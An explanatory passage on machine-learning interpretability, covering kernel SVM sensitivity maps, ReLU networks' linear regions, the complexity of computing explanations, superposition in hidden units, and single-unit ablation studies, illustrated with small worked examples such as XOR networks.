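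Their last simulation provides stronger evidence. Each example has 20 features that are −1 or 1, and either of two rules is enough to identify the class. Features 19 and 20 differ in the first class and are equal in the second. The sum of the first five features is below zero in the first class and above zero in the second. A linear SVM gave the first five features average weights between 1.92 and 1.94, and all the others at most 0.10. A quadratic SVM gave the product of features 19 and 20 an average weight of 3.64, and the other 209 products at most 0.10. Both sets of weights correctly show what their classifier relied on, but the two classifiers relied on entirely different features.

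The split is so clean partly because this quadratic kernel includes only products of features, not single features, and the square of −1 or 1 is always 1. The kernel (x·s + 1)² would also include the single features, so the SVM could combine both rules. But the example shows that the choice of kernel can determine which features look important in the same data, so an accurate map of one classifier cannot establish where the information in the data is.

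### Averaging the slope

Listing products is impractical for large scans and impossible for the Gaussian kernel, which corresponds to infinitely many of them. Rasmussen, Madsen and colleagues (2011), in a journal article with the same title as their poster, therefore summarise kernel classifiers with sensitivity maps. For every scan, the computer calculates how steeply the output changes with each voxel, squares that slope and averages over the N scans:

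sⱼ = (1/N) Σₙ (∂f/∂xⱼ at xₙ)².

The function f can be the score itself or the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to a class. If f is the score of a linear classifier, the slope is always wⱼ, and the map shows the squared weights.

Squaring prevents opposite slopes from cancelling. For x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, the slope for x₁ is 1 − 2x₂, which is 1 when x₂ is 0 and −1 when x₂ is 1. If all four combinations of 0 and 1 are equally common, the slope averages 0 and its square averages 1. The same holds for x₂, so the sensitivity map is (1, 1), which correctly shows that both features matter. The simple sum x₁ + x₂ has the same map, so the map doesn't show the direction of each effect or whether the features interact.

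*Visualization of Nonlinear Classification Models in Neuroimaging* (Rasmussen, Schmah and colleagues, 2012) showed the same loss with real scans. Six volunteers saw a flickering checkerboard on the left of a screen, on the right, on both sides or not at all. The researchers put "left" and "right" in one class and "both" and "neither" in the other, which made the task a version of XOR. They trained a classifier with a Gaussian kernel on three volunteers at a time and compared the maps from the two halves of the group. The squared maps had correlations of 0.76 to 0.81, but maps that kept the sign reached only 0.36, presumably because opposite slopes cancelled. The overall squared map also resembled the one from a task in which each of the four conditions was its own class. The map showed that the visual cortex was important, but not how the classifier combined its two sides.

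Grouping the scans before averaging recovers some of this. Rasmussen and colleagues used an algorithm to group the scans in each class by their voxel values and slopes, without using the condition each scan came from. The groups separated "left" from "right" almost perfectly. The signed maps for the separate groups had correlations of 0.53 to 0.61 and showed the direction in which each side of the visual cortex influenced the output.

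Averages also hide the fact that some features matter only in some cases. *xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the output depends on features 1, 3 and 5 if feature 0 is positive, and on features 9, 11 and 13 otherwise. A single map shows all seven as relevant. The paper's method splits the data at feature 0 and produces a map for each part, which reveals the two rules.

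### A fixed idea of similarity

An SVM with a nonlinear kernel can learn interactions between features, but the programmer decides before training how the SVM will compare inputs. Training sets only the bias and the support vectors' coefficients, though programmers often try several values of the kernel parameter σ and keep the best. Fixing the comparison in advance is a serious limitation when most features are irrelevant, because they still contribute to the similarity.

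Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, trained another type of kernel classifier to distinguish aeroplanes from trucks in photographs with a small star in one corner. The star's colour, black or white, indicated the class. With a fixed kernel, the classifier got all its training images right but only 55.8% of new ones, because the star takes up so little of the image that it barely affects the similarity between two photographs. The researchers then calculated the average slopes, used them to give influential pixels more weight in the kernel, retrained the classifier and repeated the process. Accuracy on new images rose to 100%.

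SVMs with a fixed kernel can outperform neural networks. On 121 tabular datasets, SVMs with a fixed Gaussian kernel averaged 81.8% accuracy, compared with 79.4% for neural networks and 85.4% for the adaptive kernel. But *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) notes that on some tasks, kernel methods provably need more training examples than models that learn their own features. A neural network learns such features in its hidden units, so training changes both how it compares two inputs and how much weight it gives each comparison.

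## How a multilayer network combines its inputs

### A network with two hidden units

Two hidden units are enough for a network to compute XOR, the rule "exactly one of the two features is 1". The textbook *Deep Learning* uses this problem to introduce ReLU networks, as Ma (2025) recounts in *Deep Learning Book 6.1*. With ReLU, which turns a negative sum into zero, the hidden units compute

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1),

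and the output is f = h₁ − 2h₂.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

No linear classifier can do this, because its scores for (0, 1) and (1, 0) always have the same sum as its scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1). The network's outputs sum to 2 for the first pair and 0 for the second.

A programming exercise, *Asst 5 Deep Feed Forward Networks*, fits a linear model to the four XOR cases by least squares. In the best fit, both weights are zero and the output is 0.5 for every input. According to *Chapter 8*, a university course text on XOR, the discovery that networks without hidden units cannot compute XOR helped start a decline in neural-network research that lasted from about 1969 to 1986.

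The trouble for anyone who wants to explain the network is that x₁ has no single effect. If x₁ + x₂ is between 0 and 1, only the first hidden unit is on, so f = x₁ + x₂ and raising x₁ raises the output by the same amount. If x₁ + x₂ is more than 1, both units are on, and

f = (x₁ + x₂) − 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 2 − x₁ − x₂.

Raising x₁ now lowers the output by the same amount. The effect of x₁ is +1 at (0.2, 0.3) and −1 at (0.9, 0.8). Its average effect over the whole square is zero, which is also the weight that the least-squares fit gives x₁.

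### Exact weights that hold only nearby

Every ReLU network works like this. With one hidden layer of m units, the output is

f(x) = v₁ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + … + vₘReLU(wₘ·x + bₘ) + c,

where wⱼ is the list of weights into unit j and vⱼ is the weight from that unit to the output. For a given input, some units are on and the rest output zero. As long as the same units stay on, the network is a linear classifier whose list of weights is the sum of vⱼwⱼ over those units. In the XOR network this is (1, 1) when only h₁ is on, and (1, 1) − 2(1, 1) = (−1, −1) when both are. Deeper networks behave in the same way, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

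The on/off pattern of the units therefore divides the input space into regions, each with its own linear classifier. A computer can easily find the exact local weights for any one input. But a baseline used for comparison, such as an all-black image, usually lies in another region, where those weights no longer apply. At (1, 1), for example, the local weights multiplied by the feature values add up to −2, although the output is the same as at (0, 0).

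In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick measured the distance from an input to the nearest boundary of its region, where the local weights change, in networks that recognise handwritten digits from 784 pixels. They found that this distance was roughly between 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of hidden units, or 0.002 to 0.008 for 192 units. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white in 255 steps, changing a single pixel by two steps could be enough to leave the region.

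Crossing a boundary switches one unit on or off, so with one hidden layer the local weights change only by that unit's contribution. In the XOR network, that contribution is large enough to reverse both weights. In a network with hundreds of units, it may be barely noticeable, and the old weights may remain roughly right well beyond the boundary. But small changes add up. Hanin and Rolnick also drew straight lines through a training image and the point where every pixel is 0, and each line passed through about as many regions as the network had units, though not all of those regions lie between the two points.

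### How many regions there are

In theory, adding layers can multiply the number of regions. As x₁ + x₂ rises from 0 to 2, the output of the XOR network rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, like one tooth of a saw. Doubling that output and feeding it into another copy of the two hidden units gives two teeth, and each further copy added this way doubles the number. Hanin and Rolnick describe an earlier construction by Telgarsky that makes 2ⁿ teeth with 3n + 4 units, so 34 units are enough for 1,024 teeth. But when Hanin and Rolnick added a little random noise to the weights and biases, most of the teeth disappeared.

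Trained networks have far fewer regions than these limits allow. For a network with three hidden layers of 20 units, a theorem by Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, allows up to (20 + 1)³ = 9,261 regions along a straight line, while measurements by Hanin and Rolnick suggest about 60, one per unit. On a flat plane through the input space, a formula quoted in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) guarantees that some choice of weights gives at least 21,100 regions. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick counted about half the square of the number of units, which would be about 1,800 here. A network with all 60 units in one layer would have 1,831.

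Hanin and Rolnick's explanation is that a network can have a huge number of regions only if it has units that switch on and off many times along a path. This requires very large or very precisely coordinated weights, which ordinary training is unlikely to produce. Even when they trained networks to memorise random labels, which should favour more regions, the number stayed close to what it was before training. Qi and colleagues counted every region within a bounded area for small networks with few inputs, and found that harder random-label tasks led to markedly fewer regions. In the hardest cases, the networks often failed to form a useful decision boundary, so a low count doesn't prove that a network has learned a simple solution.

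These low numbers apply to lines, planes and networks with few inputs. An image classifier has far more regions in its full input space. The clothing network from *Dive into Deep Learning* has fewer hidden units (256) than features (784), so almost any choice of weights makes every combination of on and off units possible. That gives 2²⁵⁶ regions, or about 10⁷⁷, which is too many to write out a list of weights for each. Most of these regions never contain a real picture, and a test set of 10,000 images can fall into at most 10,000 of them, but each of those images may still have its own list of weights.

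The count also depends on what researchers mean by a region. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions in use. One of their example networks, with two inputs and six hidden units, has seven regions if each on/off pattern counts separately, but it computes only three different linear functions.

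### Interactions and saturation

Two features interact if the effect of one on the output depends on the value of the other. For two features that are 0 or 1, a simple test is to calculate

f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0).

This is always 0 for the score of a linear classifier. For the XOR network it is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, which equals the weight on the product x₁x₂ with the quadratic kernel.

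Interactions can involve more than two features. A single hidden unit that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) outputs 1 if all three features are 1, and 0 for every other combination of zeros and ones. Changing one feature from 0 to 1 has no effect unless the other two are 1. A unit that adds up hundreds of pixels could in principle make the effect of each pixel depend on all the others.

Saturation occurs when a feature has already had its full effect, so that changing it a little more makes no difference. Changing the −2 in the XOR network to −1 gives g = h₁ − h₂, which outputs 1 if at least one of the features is 1. At (1, 1), both units are on and the local weights are (1, 1) − (1, 1) = (0, 0). The output stays at 1 if either feature alone is set to 0, but falls if both are.

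Someone who tested the two features one at a time would conclude that the output depends on neither. The same could happen with a network that recognises a dog by either of its ears, since covering one ear would leave the other visible. The local weights of zero are correct, but they describe only the effects of small changes. A linear classifier's weights are the same for every input, so they describe the effects of large changes too.

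### Four questions about a decision

Interactions also affect how much computation an explanation needs. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues study four questions about classifiers whose features are all 0 or 1:

- What is the smallest number of features that must be flipped to change the decision?
- What is the smallest set of features whose values guarantee the decision, whatever the other features are?
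- Does a given set of features guarantee the decision?
- If some features have given values, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to class 1?

For XOR at (1, 1), flipping either feature changes the decision, so guaranteeing it requires keeping both fixed. At the same input, the network that outputs 1 if at least one feature is 1 changes its decision only when both features are flipped, so keeping either one fixed is enough to guarantee it.

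The paper answers each question for linear classifiers, ReLU networks and decision diagrams. A decision diagram is a flowchart of yes/no questions, each about a single feature, and no path through it tests the same feature twice. Decision trees are a special case.

| Question | Linear classifier | Decision diagram | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest guaranteeing set | P | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
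| Checking a given set | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | #P-complete | P | #P-complete |

P contains the problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains problems for which a "yes" answer is quick to check given the right evidence, such as a short list of features to flip, and coNP contains those for which a "no" answer is quick to check given a counterexample. Σ₂ᵖ problems are thought to remain hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem instantly. #P problems involve counting solutions, and computer scientists believe they are harder still. A "complete" problem is among the hardest in its class.

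The first three questions are easy to answer for linear classifiers because sorting the features solves them, as it did for turning "dog" into "cat" in the four-pixel image. To find the smallest set of features that guarantees the decision, the computer ranks the features by how much flipping each would lower the score, holds the top ones fixed, sets the rest to their least favourable values, and checks whether the decision stays the same. Sorting can fail for networks because the effect of one feature can depend on the values of others.

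A network can compute any logical formula. ReLU(1 − x) turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, which gives "not", and a unit like the three-feature one above gives "and". Questions about networks therefore include hard questions about formulas, such as whether a formula is true for every possible input. Finding the smallest guaranteeing set is harder still, because there are exponentially many sets and even checking one is coNP-complete.

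Counting completions is hard for linear classifiers too. It amounts to counting how many combinations of a list of numbers add up to more than a threshold, and no known shortcut works for all lists. Counting is easier for decision diagrams, because a computer can work backwards from the answers. But Barceló and colleagues also show that a computer can quickly approximate the count closely for a linear classifier, which under standard assumptions it can't do for networks in general. If the weights are whole numbers of modest size, even the exact count is feasible for a linear classifier, but it remains #P-complete for networks.

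Deeper networks seem to be harder to explain. The classes in the table don't show this, because the problems are already hard for networks with only a few layers. Using a finer scale, Barceló and colleagues show that finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, if the weights have limited precision and a technical conjecture holds.

Even finding out whether a network is more than a linear model can be hard. Stargalla and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network has more than one region is NP-hard for networks with two or more hidden layers, although it is easy for networks with one hidden layer.

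### What worst-case results leave open

All these results concern the hardest cases in each class of models. They prove that no fast method works for every network (assuming P ≠ NP), but the networks people train may be easier. The XOR network belongs to the harder class, yet we can answer every question about it from a table of its four outputs. A hospital's network with 20 yes/no features has about a million possible inputs, and a computer can try them all. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge the focus on worst cases as a limitation. The low region counts show that trained networks can be far below the maximum on one measure of complexity, but they do not prove that explanations are easy to compute.

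The results also do not measure what people can understand. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) studies models usually regarded as transparent, including decision lists, which are ordered lists of if-then rules. It finds that computing a small set of feature changes that would alter a decision is hard for these models too, probably even when the set has only a few features. A person can read a decision list from top to bottom and still be unable to find such a set.

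### Features that never matter

The comparison also changes when the question is about the whole classifier rather than one decision. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) look for a set of features that determines the class of every possible input, so features outside the set never affect a decision. For linear classifiers, even checking whether a set does this is coNP-complete, although checking whether a set determines one decision is easy.

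A classifier with three features shows why. Suppose that it outputs class 1 if

10x₁ + 10x₂ + x₃ > 5.

The first two terms add up to 0, 10 or 20, so adding 1 never moves the total across the threshold of 5. The third feature, which has a weight of 1, therefore changes the score but never the class. This is easy to see with three features, but with hundreds, it is hard for a computer to determine whether any combination of the other weights adds up to a total close enough to the threshold for the feature to change the class.

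Finding the smallest global set is also coNP-complete for networks, which makes it easier than finding the smallest set for one decision. One decision can have an enormous number of minimal guaranteeing sets. For example, a network that outputs 1 if at least one of its two features is 1 has two such sets at the input (1, 1), one for each feature. The whole classifier has only one minimal set, so a computer can find it by testing the features one at a time, in any order, and discarding each that never matters. Hidden layers do not move this problem into a harder complexity class, so linear classifiers are easier to explain for single decisions but not for every global question.

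A set of features that must determine the class for every possible input often has to include nearly all of them. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) therefore considers sets that determine the class with at least a chosen probability. Suppose a classifier has two binary features, x₁ and x₂, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. The input (1, 0) then has class 0. If all four inputs are equally likely and neither feature is fixed, a random input has the same class with probability 3/4. Fixing x₁ at 1 lowers this probability to 1/2, and fixing both features raises it to 1. Because adding a feature to an explanation of one decision can lower the probability, methods that add or remove one feature at a time can fail.

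Averaging over all inputs removes this problem. In the same example, the average probability is 0.625 with no features fixed, 0.75 with x₁ fixed and 1 with both fixed. Because the average never falls when a feature is added, an algorithm can start with all the features and remove the unnecessary ones one at a time. Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that this takes polynomial time even for neural networks, if the probabilities come from a fixed data set. The corresponding problem for a single decision remains NP-hard.

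That guarantee can mean very little for measurements such as brain scans. The definition compares an example with others in the data set that have exactly the same values for the chosen features. If one voxel has a different value in every scan, each scan matches only itself, and that voxel alone counts as determining the class. To avoid this, researchers would have to group the values into ranges, and the explanation would then depend on the ranges they chose.

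### Networks without interactions

A network can be nonlinear and still easy to question if its features do not interact. A neural additive model has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs:

F(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

Each f can be any curve, so raising a patient's blood pressure might lower the score up to some point and raise it after that. But the effect never depends on the patient's age. To find the smallest guaranteeing set, the computer calculates the most each feature could lower the score and then sorts the features, much as it does for a linear classifier. The calculation uses a verifier, a program that proves what a network can output over a whole range of inputs. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) notes that the number of verifier queries grows only in proportion to the number of features.

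They then allow components that take several features at once, such as f₁₂(x₁, x₂). Even if the number of features per component is capped, finding the smallest guaranteeing set is again Σ₂ᵖ-hard, as it is for networks in general. The difficulty of this problem therefore comes from interactions between features, not from curved effects of single features.

Refaeli and colleagues avoid the problem either by limiting how much the components overlap or by requiring a stricter guarantee. Under the stricter guarantee, a feature may take different values in different components. Suppose x₂ is free and appears in two components, whose outputs are −2 and 3 when x₂ is 0, and 3 and −2 when x₂ is 1. The total is 1 either way, so the decision is safe. The stricter test also covers outputs of −2 and −2, which cannot occur together, and so rejects the explanation. Any set of features that passes still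 guarantees the decision, but it may include more features than necessary. On nine benchmarks, their explanations were considerably smaller than those from standard methods that remove one feature at a time, and the models were more accurate than purely additive ones.

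## How a network spreads what it has learned over its hidden units

Because features interact, a multilayer network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but we might still be able to interpret its hidden units one by one. The last layer is a linear classifier whose inputs are the outputs of the hidden units before it. If one of those units detected ears, another whiskers and another wheels, we could use the last layer's weights to explain the decision in terms of those features.

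### One unit per concept, or many

Such a network would have what *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls a local representation, with one unit for each item. In a distributed representation, each item corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many items.

In their example, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. Training changes the connections from all the units that are active for chimpanzees. Many of the same units are active for gorillas, so the network now also predicts, though less strongly, that gorillas like onions.

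A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose there are five hidden units. The first two are active for every ape, and the other three are active only for chimpanzees, gorillas and gibbons respectively. The output "likes onions" is a weighted sum of the five, and all the weights start at zero. Training on chimpanzees until the output for them is 1 gives the weights (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0), and the output for gorillas is then 2/3. If the network also has to learn that gibbons do not like onions, small training steps on both facts lead to the weights

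(0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0, −0.4).

The output is now 1 for chimpanzees, 0 for gibbons and 0.4 for gorillas. The fact about chimpanzees is spread over three weights, the chimpanzee unit's 0.6 and two weights of 0.2 that affect every ape. The gorilla unit has a weight of zero, so the output for gorillas comes entirely from those two shared weights. Hinton and colleagues say that nobody can point to the place where such a network stores a particular item.

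If the patterns for different apes had no units in common, learning about one would never disturb the others, but the network would also learn nothing about gorillas from chimpanzees. Hinton and colleagues expect very different kinds of thing, such as mental images and sentence structures, to have separate groups of units, with distributed patterns inside each group. They also doubt that local representations are as transparent as they look. A programmer who sets every connection by hand may feel sure they understand the network, but if its behavior depends on the whole pattern of influences, "this understanding can often be illusory".

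### The hidden units of a sonar classifier

Gorman and Sejnowski made an early attempt to interpret hidden units in a 1988 paper on classifying sonar echoes. According to *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, the notes that accompany their data, the task was to distinguish echoes off a metal cylinder from echoes off a rock of roughly the same shape. Each of the 208 echoes had 60 features, which measured the energy in different frequency bands. In one series of experiments, they trained networks on half the echoes, tested them on the other half, and averaged the results over ten runs.

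| Hidden units | Correct on training echoes | Correct on test echoes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.3% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 96.2% | 85.7% |
| 3 | 98.1% | 87.6% |
| 6 | 99.4% | 89.3% |
| 12 | 99.8% | 90.4% |
| 24 | 100.0% | 89.2% |

Each hidden unit has 60 incoming weights, so a reader can plot them as a curve and see which frequencies excite the unit. This is manageable for two or three units, but 12 units have 720 incoming weights and another 24 leading to the two outputs.

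The table also suggests that what a hidden unit does depends on how many others there are. Networks with three hidden units did nearly as well as networks with 24, so the work done by three units in one network is presumably spread over many more in another. The runs also started from different random weights, and with 12 units their test accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.8 percentage points. But similar accuracy does not show that the hidden units ended up doing similar things.

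### What one weight means

A weight between a hidden unit and the output is hard to interpret without the layers around it. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) gives a network that computes XOR with a single hidden unit. The hidden and output units each output 1 if the weighted sum of their inputs exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The two input features connect to both the hidden unit and the output, always with a weight of 1. The hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5, so it turns on only if both features are 1. Its weight to the output is −2, and the output's threshold is 0.5.

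For (1, 0) the output unit receives 1 and turns on. For (1, 1) it receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the weight of −2 keeps it off when both features are 1. If the hidden unit's threshold were 0.5 instead of 1.5, the hidden unit would turn on whenever either feature was 1. The output unit would then receive −1 for (1, 0) and 0 for (1, 1), so the same weight of −2 would keep it off when even one feature was 1, and it would never turn on.

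Later layers matter for the same reason. If this small network's output fed into another unit through a negative weight, everything that raised the output would lower that unit's input.

Even the size of a weight can be arbitrary. The XOR network with two ReLU units contains h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which has a weight of −2 to the output. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 makes its output ten times as large, and changing the −2 to −0.2 cancels this exactly, so the network still computes the same function. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, does not change the output either. Comparing "unit 17" in two separately trained networks is therefore meaningless unless someone first works out which units correspond.

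### Three concepts in two hidden units

Training might be expected to give each useful concept a unit of its own, since overlapping patterns interfere with each other. One explanation for why it often doesn't is that there are more useful concepts than units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call the result superposition: a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction that overlaps with others. (They call the concepts features, but they mean things like "floppy ear", not the input numbers of a classifier.)

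They studied this in a small network that has to squeeze n numbers into m hidden units and then recover them:

h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each number in x is the strength of one concept, and the matching column of W is that concept's direction in the hidden layer. To recover that strength, the network takes the dot product of the hidden activity and the same direction, adds a bias and applies ReLU.

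Three concepts fit into two hidden units if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87).

The cosine of the angle between any two of them is −0.5, which is how much one concept at full strength adds to the reading of another. With a bias of zero, this gives:

| Active concepts | Hidden units | Readings before ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
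| first and second | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a single active concept exactly, because ReLU removes the negative interference. Two active concepts weaken each other to half strength, and three cancel out completely.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often concepts occur together. If each is active in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active in only about 1 input in 3,400. If each is active in half the inputs, that rises to 1 input in 2. The alternative is to give two concepts a unit each and drop the third. For concepts that are either absent or at full strength, the average squared error is then p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a concept is active, because the network's best output for the missing concept is always p. The triangle's average squared error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³,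 which is smaller whenever p is below 1/3 and about 65 times smaller when p is 1%.

The drawback is that neither hidden unit represents a concept by itself. If the first unit has the value −0.5, the second or the third concept may be active, and we can tell which only by checking the other unit. Researchers call a unit that responds to several unrelated concepts polysemantic.

Elhage and colleagues found this trade-off when they trained a network with two hidden units on five concepts of unequal importance. When all the concepts were nearly always active, the network represented only the two most important, giving each its own dimension. When each concept was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored the four most important as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of about 0.31,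 so they interfere positively. ReLU alone no longer removes this interference, but adding a negative bias can.

Without ReLU, the same network never benefits from storing more concepts than it has hidden units, because every overlap causes an error. With ReLU and many units, it has room for many more concepts than units. A space with n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n.

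Later theory has mostly refined this picture. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) analyses the same model with equally important concepts. Depending on the data and the number of hidden units, the network may store no more concepts than it has units, store more but drop some, or store all of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, adds that concepts tend to get cleaner directions if they are frequent, are important or need to be read accurately. This would make rare concepts the hardest to find in individual units. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), the overlaps between directions are small when a few concepts share many units and become substantial as more concepts have to fit.

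The researchers chose the concepts in these networks themselves, so they can easily calculate the number of dimensions per concept, which is 2/3 for the triangle. Nobody has a list of the concepts in a trained image classifier, so they can't simply be counted. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of their result carries over to real networks, and suspected that the neat geometric shapes were partly a peculiarity of the small model. Real networks do contain polysemantic units. Some units in image networks respond to one clear thing, such as a curve at a certain angle, but such units seem to be rare in large language models. Superposition is a plausible reason for this, and it is why researchers train sparse autoencoders, which are second networks meant to separate the mixed concepts.

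### Removing units one at a time

Some hidden units respond mainly to one class. Even if a unit is active for cats and hardly anything else, the network may not depend on it to classify something as a cat. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed units to test whether those that respond mainly to one class matter more than others.

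They used three image classifiers: a network with two hidden layers for handwritten digits (the MNIST data set), an 11-layer convolutional network for small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and a 50-layer network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A convolutional network applies each of its detectors at every position in the image, so there they removed a detector at all positions together. Removing a unit meant fixing its output at zero. For each unit they calculated a selectivity index,

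(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class that excites it most and μ_rest its average for all other classes. A unit with averages of 8 and 2 has an index of 0.6. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

Highly selective units were no more important than the others. On the digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, and many highly selective units could be removed with hardly any effect. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Nearly all of that correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Another measure, which also scores units highly if they carry information about several classes, did not predict importance well either.

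Morcos and colleagues also removed growing numbers of units in random order. Networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy after fewer removals than networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 networks with the same design and training images, the five that did best on new images withstood the removals better than the five that did worst. Studying single units may therefore be least useful for explaining the networks that do best on new images, which are arguably the ones most worth explaining.

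There are two reasons not to read too much into the first result. The first is redundancy. If two units do the same job, removing only one of them may change nothing, just as covering one ear of the dog did. Leavitt and Morcos make this point in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), which reviews earlier removal studies with conflicting results. One study that removed several units together found that selectivity did help. The second reason is that Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity only for classes, and warned that their result might not extend to simpler properties, such as the orientation of lines. Another of the reviewed studies, by Ukita, found that units selective for orientation mattered more than other units.

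The other reason is that overall accuracy can hide damage to one class. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing a single unit tended to harm a few specific classes, and harmed them more than removing a random direction (a random mixture of units). The difference in overall accuracy was small. That is to be expected, because in a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes, cutting the accuracy for one class from 80% to 40% lowers overall accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points. Other classes may even gain from the removal, which would make the overall drop smaller still. For explaining why the network called a picture a cat, the 40-point drop within a class is the more relevant figure.

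The measured effect of removing a unit also depends on the value used to replace its activity. When Morcos and colleagues fixed units in networks trained on CIFAR-10 at their average activity instead of zero, performance fell more, which is surprising because the average seems more neutral. Experimenters have to choose what counts as "absent" when they remove units, just as they have to choose a baseline when they measure the contributions of input features.

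Removing selective units from a finished network can show whether the network relies on them, but not whether it had to develop them. Leavitt and Morcos therefore added a term to the loss that discouraged class selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) summarises their finding that networks do not need to learn class-selective units and that such units sometimes make them worse. The paper concludes that looking for class selectivity in single units may be a red herring. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found, however, that selectivity is important for learning in the first few passes through the training images. A selective unit in a finished network might therefore be partly a leftover from early training, though that is a guess.

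### Equal answers from different insides

Two networks can also give the same answers with hidden units that do different things. The XOR network from before computes

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

Another network with two hidden units computes

g = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

| x₁ | x₂ | Hidden units of f | Hidden units of g | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
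| 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The first network, f, counts the active features and subtracts 2 if both are active. Its hidden units have the same values for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so they don't show which feature was active. The second network, g, has one hidden unit for "the first but not the second" and another for "the second but not the first". These units do show which feature was active, but they have the same values for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Removing the second hidden unit also affects the two networks differently. If an output above 0.5 counts as "exactly one", f is then wrong only for (1, 1), and g is wrong only for (0, 1).

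The two networks give the same outputs when every input is 0 or 1. Values in between can distinguish them, but not always. At (0.9, 0), both networks output 0.9. The local weights there are (1, 1) for f and (1, −1) for g, so increasing x₁ raises both outputs equally, while increasing x₂ raises the output of f and lowers the output of g. If x₂ rises to 0.1, f outputs 1.0 and g outputs 0.8. At (0.5, 0.5), f outputs 1 and g outputs 0. An explanation of f would therefore be wrong for g, even if both had been trained on the same four examples and had perfect accuracy.

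Someone who looks inside can tell which of these two networks they have, but may still find more than one way to describe how it works. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the standards of mechanistic interpretability single out one explanation for a given behaviour. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list and test every candidate explanation.

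The answer was no in every case. The same network could contain several circuits (parts that reproduce its behaviour without the rest), and one circuit could have several interpretations. Méloux and colleagues also tested whether interventions on a network had the effects that a step-by-step algorithm predicted. Several algorithms passed this test for the same network, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the hidden activity.

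The second unit of f shows how one circuit can have more than one interpretation. When each feature is 0 or 1, the unit's output, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), equals both the product x₁x₂ and the smaller of the two features. A researcher could describe the unit as multiplying the features, taking their minimum or measuring how far their sum exceeds 1, and all three descriptions would match its output on the four possible inputs. At (0.5, 0.5), the descriptions give 0.25, 0.5 and 0, and only the third matches the unit's output.

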